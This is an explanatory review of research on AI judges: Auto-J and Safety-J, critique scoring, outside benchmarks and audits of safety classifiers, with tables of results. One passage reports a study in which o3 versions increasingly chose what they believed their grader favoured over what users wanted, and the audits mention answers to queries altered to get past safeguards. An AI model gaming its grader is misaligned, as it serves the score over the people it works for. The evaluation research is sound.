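GPT-3.5's lead over Auto-J in CriticEval conflicts with the MetaCritique ranking. Sun and colleagues used only flawed answers for MetaCritique, which can't fully explain the conflict because GPT-3.5 also led on the worst answers in CriticEval, by 5.80 to 4.87. The difference in scoring is a more likely cause. MetaCritique rewarded Auto-J for coverage, though GPT-3.5 made fewer false statements, and CriticEval usually gave inaccurate critiques low scores.

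Auto-J did worst on correct answers, scoring 3.10 compared with 3.65 for LLaMA-2-chat-13B and 6.04 for GPT-3.5. This is probably because of its training data. GPT-4 had been told to list shortcomings when it wrote the initial critiques, so Auto-J had little chance to learn how to say that an answer is fine. The salmon critique is another example of this.

Auto-J also scored lower than LLaMA-2-chat-13B on harmful requests (4.96 versus 6.50). Training on general critiques seems to have made the model worse at explaining why an answer is dangerous, which supports the lab's decision to build a separate safety judge.

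### Training Safety-J on its own scores

The lab used MetaCritique's score both to decide what Safety-J should learn and to evaluate it. Unlike in the original test, human experts wrote the reference critiques, which removed one of the test's main weaknesses. Liu and colleagues also used Qwen-72B-Chat instead of GPT-4 to split the critiques into AIUs and check them.

The first two versions, M1 and M2, wrote new critiques for the answers in the training set. The team compared the two models' scores on a separate validation set of 150 English and 150 Chinese examples. They marked the better model's critiques as preferred throughout the training set and the other model's as rejected. They then trained the better model further on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which produced M3. The team repeated the process with the best two of the three models to make M4, and did the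 same again to make M5.

The team therefore chose between models rather than between individual critiques, so they needed expert references for only 300 examples instead of about 19,000. But if the better model wrote a false or weak critique of a particular answer, the training still favoured that critique. A model trained on such pairs learns whatever usually distinguishes the two models' critiques. M2 had learned from more detailed critiques and scored well above M1 on the test sets, so the first round may mainly have taught the model to include more detail.

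The final tests used 299 English examples from DiaSafety and 300 Chinese ones based on Flames queries:

| Judge | English precision | English recall | English F1 | Chinese precision | Chinese recall | Chinese F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-J | 90.2 | 70.7 | 76.0 | 91.3 | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| ShieldLM 7B | 90.5 | 67.4 | 73.4 | 92.1 | 62.8 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 61.3 | 67.2 | 93.4 | 69.0 | 74.4 |
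| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 60.3 | 67.3 | 95.8 | 58.4 | 66.9 |
| Auto-J 13B | 83.3 | 51.3 | 58.4 | 61.7 | 33.3 | 37.1 |

Safety-J has the highest F1 in both languages because of its recall. Its critiques are about as factual as ShieldLM's but cover more of what the experts wrote. Its improvement from M1 to M5 also came from recall, since precision was already around 90% in M1 and hardly changed. Much of the rise in recall came between M1 and M2, before any preference training, so a good part of it was due to the detailed critiques in M2's training data.

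The Chinese result calls for some caution because Qwen-72B-Chat both wrote the Chinese critiques used to train Safety-J and scored the critiques in this test. It may have been more likely to rate statements in its own style as true, or to match them to a reference. Safety-J's lead over ShieldLM 7B is 10.5 points in Chinese but only 2.6 in English, where Llama3-70B wrote the training critiques. Such a bias could explain the difference, but so could Safety-J's large amount of Chinese training data.

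The six-point rise in labeling accuracy on Flames between M1 and M5, or 18 more correct labels out of 300, doesn't depend on Qwen's scoring, because human experts supplied the labels. The later rounds therefore seem to have improved labeling accuracy as well as the score they were designed to raise.

### Using critiques to repair answers

A more practical test of a critique is whether it helps to fix the answer. Liu and colleagues had Qwen-14B-Chat answer 100 Flames queries, and human experts judged 42 of the answers safe. Safety-J and ShieldLM then wrote critiques, and Qwen-14B-Chat revised its answers using the critiques.

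| Critiques used for the revision | Safe answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 42 |
| ShieldLM 7B | 51 |
| ShieldLM 14B | 51 |
| Safety-J, M1 | 61 |
| Safety-J, M5 | 78 |

This is the best evidence that Safety-J's critiques are useful, because the outcome doesn't depend on how many points a critique covers. The difference between M5 and ShieldLM is also too large to be plausibly due to chance.

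It is less clear what in the critiques caused the improvement. The team did not test how Qwen-14B-Chat revised its answers when simply asked to make them safer, or when given only the label "unsafe". M5 labels Flames answers more accurately than M1, so some of its advantage may come from better verdicts rather than better explanations. The team also measured only safety, so a revision that became safe by refusing to help would count as a success even if the question deserved a useful reply.

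Lan and colleagues did test revision without a critique. On mathematics and code, models fixed 14.4% of wrong answers with no critique, 13.0% with a critique they had written themselves and 43.7% with a human-checked one. On language tasks, the models' own critiques helped slightly. The comparison matters because a poor critique can help no more than a second attempt without one.

### Later work on critiques

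The lab soon applied the same approach to factual errors. *Halu-J* (Wang, Chern and colleagues, 2024) introduced a 7-billion-parameter judge that uses several pieces of evidence to classify a claim as true, false or unverifiable. It sorts the evidence by relevance and discusses it in a critique. Like Auto-J, it gives its verdict after the critique.

In one example, the models judged the claim that the Aegean Sea is far from the Black Sea. Mistral-7B, an open model, wrote that the two seas are close but still labelled the claim true. Halu-J identified the passage describing how the seas connect and labelled the claim false.

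Wang and colleagues report that Halu-J's critiques scored close to GPT-4o's. On the team's own test, which uses several pieces of evidence, Halu-J labelled 91% of claims correctly, against 83% for GPT-4o, but it trailed GPT-4o on four of the five other tests. Preference training raised Halu-J's accuracy on the team's own test only from 90% to 91%.

*Counsel* (2026) reports that most earlier benchmarks still tested judges only on their verdicts. It provides a public dataset in which people assess both the verdicts and the critiques of judges that evaluate AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

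Several other papers from 2026 score critiques against points made by people, using a stricter form of F1. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), precision is the share of a critique's points that match a human critique. True but trivial remarks therefore lower the score, whereas they don't lower precision in MetaCritique, which checks only whether each point is factual.

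*EnGRICH* (2026) also requires one-to-one matching, so that a single vague statement can't get credit for several human points. Its F1 score is 2M / (a + h), where M is the total value of the matches, a is the number of points in the critique and h is the number in the human checklist. If four of the eight points in the earlier critique fully match four of the seven reference points, the critique scores 8/15, or 0.53, instead of MetaCritique's 0.65.

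The stricter rule discourages padding but makes the problem with creative tasks worse, because a good point that no person made now counts against the critique. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) partly addresses this for creative writing by having three people assess each pair of texts and merging their comments into one checklist. This gives a critique more points to match, but an original and correct observation can still go unrewarded.

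## Outside tests of the verdicts

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the Auto-J paper for its 2024 meeting. Other researchers soon used the model as a baseline, as Lan and colleagues did for critiques, and used its test pairs to compare other judges. Several also ran Auto-J on data its makers had not chosen.

### Auto-J on unfamiliar material

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, ran four fine-tuned judges on each other's test sets and on several public benchmarks. The four were Auto-J, PandaLM, JudgeLM (which also compares two answers) and Prometheus (which grades a single answer). The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for Auto-J and for a late-2023 version of GPT-4:

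| Test | The judge's task | Auto-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's test set | Choose between two answers | 77.8 | 84.2 |
| PandaLM's test set | Choose between two answers | 72.2 | 75.8 |
| Auto-J's test set | Choose between two answers, in both orders | 53.6 | 56.9 |
| MT-Bench | Choose between two conversations of several turns | 51.7 | 66.9 |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | Choose the answer that follows the instruction | 70.0 | 93.5 |
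| LLMBar, four misleading sets | The same, but the worse answer looks better | 20.9–46.8 | 64.2–76.6 |
| SALAD-Bench | Choose the safer answer | 86.9 | 98.8 |
| ToxicChat | Detect toxic messages | 87.4 | 94.5 |
| HaluEval, three sets | Detect factual errors | 53.1–63.1 | 72.0–84.5 |

Auto-J held up well on ordinary comparisons. It beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test set, where PandaLM scored 69.0%. That result is better evidence than the one on JudgeLM's test set, because people labelled PandaLM's set, while JudgeLM's labels came from GPT-4.

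On Auto-J's test set, Huang and colleagues got nearly the same score for Auto-J as the lab did (53.6% against 55.0%). But they measured GPT-4 at 56.9%, well below the 62.3% that the lab had measured with an earlier version. Auto-J therefore trails GPT-4 by about three points or seven, depending on the version of GPT-4 and perhaps on the prompt. The lab had wanted to avoid this kind of inconsistency in commercial judges.

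Auto-J's ratings of single answers also held up on outside data, though less well. On Prometheus's test set, they correlated at about 0.6 with the reference grades, which GPT-4 had written. GPT-3.5 did about as well, and the newer GPT-4 reached 0.74.

Auto-J did worse on MT-Bench because its training data contained only the first turn of each conversation. The other three fine-tuned judges had also trained on single turns, and they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%.

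The LLMBar results are more worrying. Each pair has one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. In the four misleading sets, the answer that fails is the more attractive one, for example because it is longer or more fluent. Auto-J scored between 21% and 24% on three of these sets, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the errors may be ties, which Auto-J can declare and LLMBar doesn't allow, but most probably come from a preference for the more polished answer.

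The lab's own tests could easily miss this fault, because in ordinary chatbot data the more polished answer is usually also the better one, so a judge can do well by rewarding polish. Auto-J's training data was mostly of this kind.

A judge's preference for polish does more damage when developers train another model on the judge's scores, because that model can learn to produce whatever scores well. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found that as training went on, versions of OpenAI's o3 increasingly chose what they believed their grader favored over what users or developers wanted.

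Auto-J also trailed GPT-4 on toxicity and safety. Its 87.4% accuracy on ToxicChat overstates its ability, because most messages in that set are harmless and a judge can be right most of the time while handling the toxic ones badly. F1 scores, which drop more when a judge mishandles toxic messages, were 52.2 for Auto-J and 82.8 for GPT-4. Huang and colleagues had also searched for the cut-off on Auto-J's 1-to-10 scale that best separated toxic messages from harmless ones, so someone without labelled examples could expect a lower score.

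### Is Auto-J only a classifier?

Huang and colleagues argue that these weaknesses arise because fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier", which has learned to sort one kind of input and lost the general ability to follow instructions. They offer several pieces of evidence, but Auto-J fits the argument less well than the other judges do.

They first rewrote the judges' prompts to ask about one aspect of an answer, such as its safety. The new prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy on SALAD-Bench from 71.8% to 86.9%, so Auto-J had evidently kept some ability to act on a new instruction. On HaluEval and ToxicChat, none of its scores moved by more than 1.4 points. They report that Auto-J's results stayed roughly the same, which is true of these two benchmarks but not of SALAD-Bench.

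They also added a few worked examples to the prompts, which often helps a general model. Auto-J's accuracy on PandaLM's test set fell from 72.2% to 68.4%, but GPT-4's fell further, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so this result doesn't show whether Auto-J acts as a narrow classifier or a general model.

The most direct test was to replace the judges with classifiers. Huang and colleagues trained three new models on each judge's training data: a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model that wrote its verdict as text, the same Vicuna model with its text output replaced by a layer that only picks a label, and DeBERTa, a classifier about a twentieth of Vicuna's size. If DeBERTa does as well as the released judge, the judge's ability to write does not improve its verdicts.

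| Test set | Released judge | Vicuna, writing | Vicuna, labels only | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4 | 82.4 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| PandaLM | 69.0 | 72.4 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| Auto-J | 53.6 | 47.6 | 46.8 | 31.7 |

DeBERTa matched JudgeLM and beat PandaLM, but on Auto-J's test set it did little better than a judge that always declares a tie. Huang and colleagues suggest that many of Auto-J's test cases were too long for DeBERTa, which can read only 512 tokens. Auto-J's training set may also have been too small for a model that starts with less general knowledge.

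The two Vicuna models give a fairer comparison, because they differ only in how they deliver the verdict. They scored within a point of each other on Auto-J's data, which agrees with the lab's own finding that Auto-J was just as accurate when trained without critiques. Auto-J's lead over both Vicuna models may be due to its size, since it has nearly twice as many parameters.

Part of the argument applies to Auto-J, because writing out a judgment seems to add little to its accuracy. The claim that a fine-tuned judge works only on material like its training data fits Auto-J less well, given its results on the JudgeLM and PandaLM sets. The variety of its 58 scenarios may have helped, but nobody has tested its effect separately.

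Huang and colleagues also propose a way to keep using such judges. They measure how uncertain a judge is while it writes, using the average entropy of its word choices:

H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

Here T is the number of tokens in the judgment, and pₜ(v) is the probability that the judge gives to token v at step t. H is low when the judge puts most of its probability on one token at nearly every step, and high when it spreads its probability over many. They then subtract the same quantity for the judge's base model, so the result reflects what the judge learned in fine-tuning. GPT-4 re-judges the less certain half of the cases.

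With this help, Auto-J rose from 72.2% to 76.3% on PandaLM's test set and from 53.6% to 57.7% on its own test set, both slightly above GPT-4 alone. On SALAD-Bench, using the original prompt, it rose from 72.8% to 93.9%, still below GPT-4's 98.8%. A user would pay for half as many GPT-4 calls as with GPT-4 alone. The gains also show that Auto-J's uncertainty helps predict when it is wrong.

### Answers that are objectively right or wrong

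Most of these tests rely on somebody's preference, but *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses hard questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The researchers kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. This gave 350 pairs in which both answers come from the same model and have the same style. The correct and incorrect answers also have about the same average length (562 and 561 tokens), so a judge gains nothing by preferring longer ones.

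Each judge sees every pair in both orders. It scores if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie once. A verdict that flips with the order counts as wrong. The table shows some of the results:

| Judge | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 |
| Skywork 70B, fine-tuned | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 |
| Skywork 8B, fine-tuned | 53.4 |
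| Auto-J | 36.6 |
| PandaLM | 13.1 |

Tan and colleagues compare these scores with a random baseline of 50% and conclude that Auto-J and most other fine-tuned judges do worse than guessing. This is too harsh, because the right baseline depends on how the judge guesses. A judge that picks an answer at random and keeps it when the order changes will score 50%, but one that guesses again for each order has to be right both times, which happens in ½ × ½ = 25% of cases. Auto-J's score lies between 25% and 50%.

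Auto-J's verdict changed with the order of the answers on 43.7% of the pairs. On the remaining 56.3%, it chose the correct answer about 65% of the time, which is better than chance, although ties make this figure approximate.

Auto-J's main problem on JudgeBench was sensitivity to the order of the answers. It gave the same verdict in both orders 56% of the time, compared with 83% in the lab's own test, so training on each pair in both orders had not made it consistent in general. Together with the LLMBar results, this suggests that Auto-J relies heavily on how an answer looks. It tends to choose wrongly when appearances mislead, and its verdict tends to change with the order when two answers look alike.

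Auto-J's age explains part of the gap. Skywork 8B is smaller than Auto-J, but its developers built it on the newer Llama 3.1, which scored 40.9% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a small open model can therefore still produce a useful judge. The highest score in the paper is o3-mini's, but it is a poor guide to the best judges of late 2026 because companies have since released much stronger models.

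Tan and colleagues also tested whether judging answers to a hard question is easier than answering it. They had four models solve the questions and compared the results with their scores as judges. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The two scores differed more within subjects, with all four models better at judging mathematics than solving it and worse at judging code than writing it. Still, a judge that can't work out the answer will usually struggle to recognise it, which limits how much any training on critiques could have helped a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023.

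### Judging ability as a measure of the model

Pengfei Liu, with Yixin Liu and Arman Cohan of Yale, later studied the same connection for open-ended requests. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025), they asked whether the models that write the best answers are also the best judges. They use "alignment" to mean how well a model follows instructions and gives helpful answers, which is broader than safety.

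They ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to those of a fixed rival, and again by how often each model, acting as judge, agreed with GPT-4o about which of two answers was better. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of mostly technical requests, and 0.84 on AlpacaEval, which has more open-ended requests.

These figures exclude every pair on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which was about half of them. With those pairs included, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.74. The result was also weaker when a less capable model replaced GPT-4o as the authority.

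The team turned this finding into a benchmark called AlignEval, which ranks models by how well they judge 2,671 fixed pairs. It saves money because GPT-4o or Claude labels the pairs once, and after that nobody has to pay a judge to read each new model's answers. AlignEval serves the same purpose as Auto-J in a different way.

AlignEval's ranking of 23 models had a correlation of 0.86 with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes when it used GPT-4o's labels, and 0.89 when it used Claude's. The correlation was 0.76 for AlpacaEval and 0.91 for Arena-Hard, both of which need a model to judge every answer. IFEval, a simple set of automatic checks on whether a model obeys instructions such as length limits, reached 0.92 by itself, and combining it with AlignEval raised this only to 0.95.

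The AlignEval paper warns that a developer could raise a model's AlignEval rank by fine-tuning it to judge, without improving its answers. Auto-J is such a model. Its training improved its verdicts on pairs of answers but was not intended to make it a better assistant.

### Safety judges since Safety-J

No outside group appears to have published a test of Safety-J's verdicts. Three audits from 2026 examined other safety judges, so their results apply to Safety-J only by analogy.

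The closest to Safety-J's purpose is a test of judges on Chinese answers. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, collected 37,660 answers from four Chinese models to risky queries, most of which they had altered to get past the models' safeguards. One of the authors, Jing Shao, works at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, to which GAIR also belongs. The table shows how seven safety judges did on the answers to the altered queries:

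| Judge | Unsafe answers caught (%) | Safe answers wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as unsafe | 60.2 | 14.9 |
| MD-Judge | 46.8 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as safe | 45.4 | 6.8 |
| PolyGuard | 43.5 | 68.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1 | 8.1 |
| NemoGuard | 25.7 | 5.7 |
| WildGuard | 23.1 | 3.1 |

Even the best judge missed more than a third of the unsafe answers, and the one with the fewest false alarms missed more than three quarters. These misses are hard to see in accuracy scores because about 80% of the answers were safe, so a judge that called everything safe would be right about 80% of the time. WildGuard's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 82.1%. The lab reported Safety-J's accuracy on mostly balanced sets, which avoids the worst of this problem but still doesn't show how many unsafe answers Safety-J would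 miss in use.

Some of these errors are disagreements about what counts as unsafe. The labels follow a strict internal policy, under which a faithful translation of a French sentence praising smoking is unsafe. General-purpose models supplied most of the labels. Three experts checked only samples, and they checked more where the models disagreed.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) used human labels for 6,642 answers that models had given under attempts to break their safeguards. On a balanced selection of these answers, four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, were right only slightly more than half the time on average (the paper reports 53% in one place and 57% in another). On some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

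This doesn't mean that safety judges are useless in general, because the team only labelled answers that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That excluded plain refusals, which any judge should get right, and kept many misleading cases. The annotators considered only 22% of the flagged answers harmful, so most of the apparent successes in this collection were false alarms. This is the more useful figure for a researcher who measures attacks with a single judge. The team recommends correcting success rates for the judge's known errors and collecting several flagged answers per request before concluding that an attack worked.

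Custom definitions of safety cause a different kind of error. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges (ten general models and three safety judges) a written definition of what is unsafe and then changed it. One new definition allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content. Another banned even neutral information, which made a request for self-harm resources unsafe.

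Under a changed definition, more than 15% of the verdicts on a set of prompts in four languages should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5%. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 points. With the original definition, they had done equally well whether or not they could see it, which suggests they were mostly applying what they had learned in training.

The judges could follow unfamiliar rules in other settings. When Alloula and colleagues removed all mention of safety and asked for "class 1" or "class 2" under the same rules, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. Most could also apply an absurd definition under which only ball sports were unsafe. Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard did poorly on that task, probably because their training had tied the word "unsafe" firmly to real dangers.

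Safety-J responded to written rules in the custom-rules test by Liu and colleagues. But Alloula and colleagues changed rules to contradict what the judges had learned, and Safety-J could well have the same difficulty because it was trained on fixed labels.

Some developers now train safety judges directly for this task. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, the third safety judge in the study, with reinforcement learning on exercises in labelling content under a policy.
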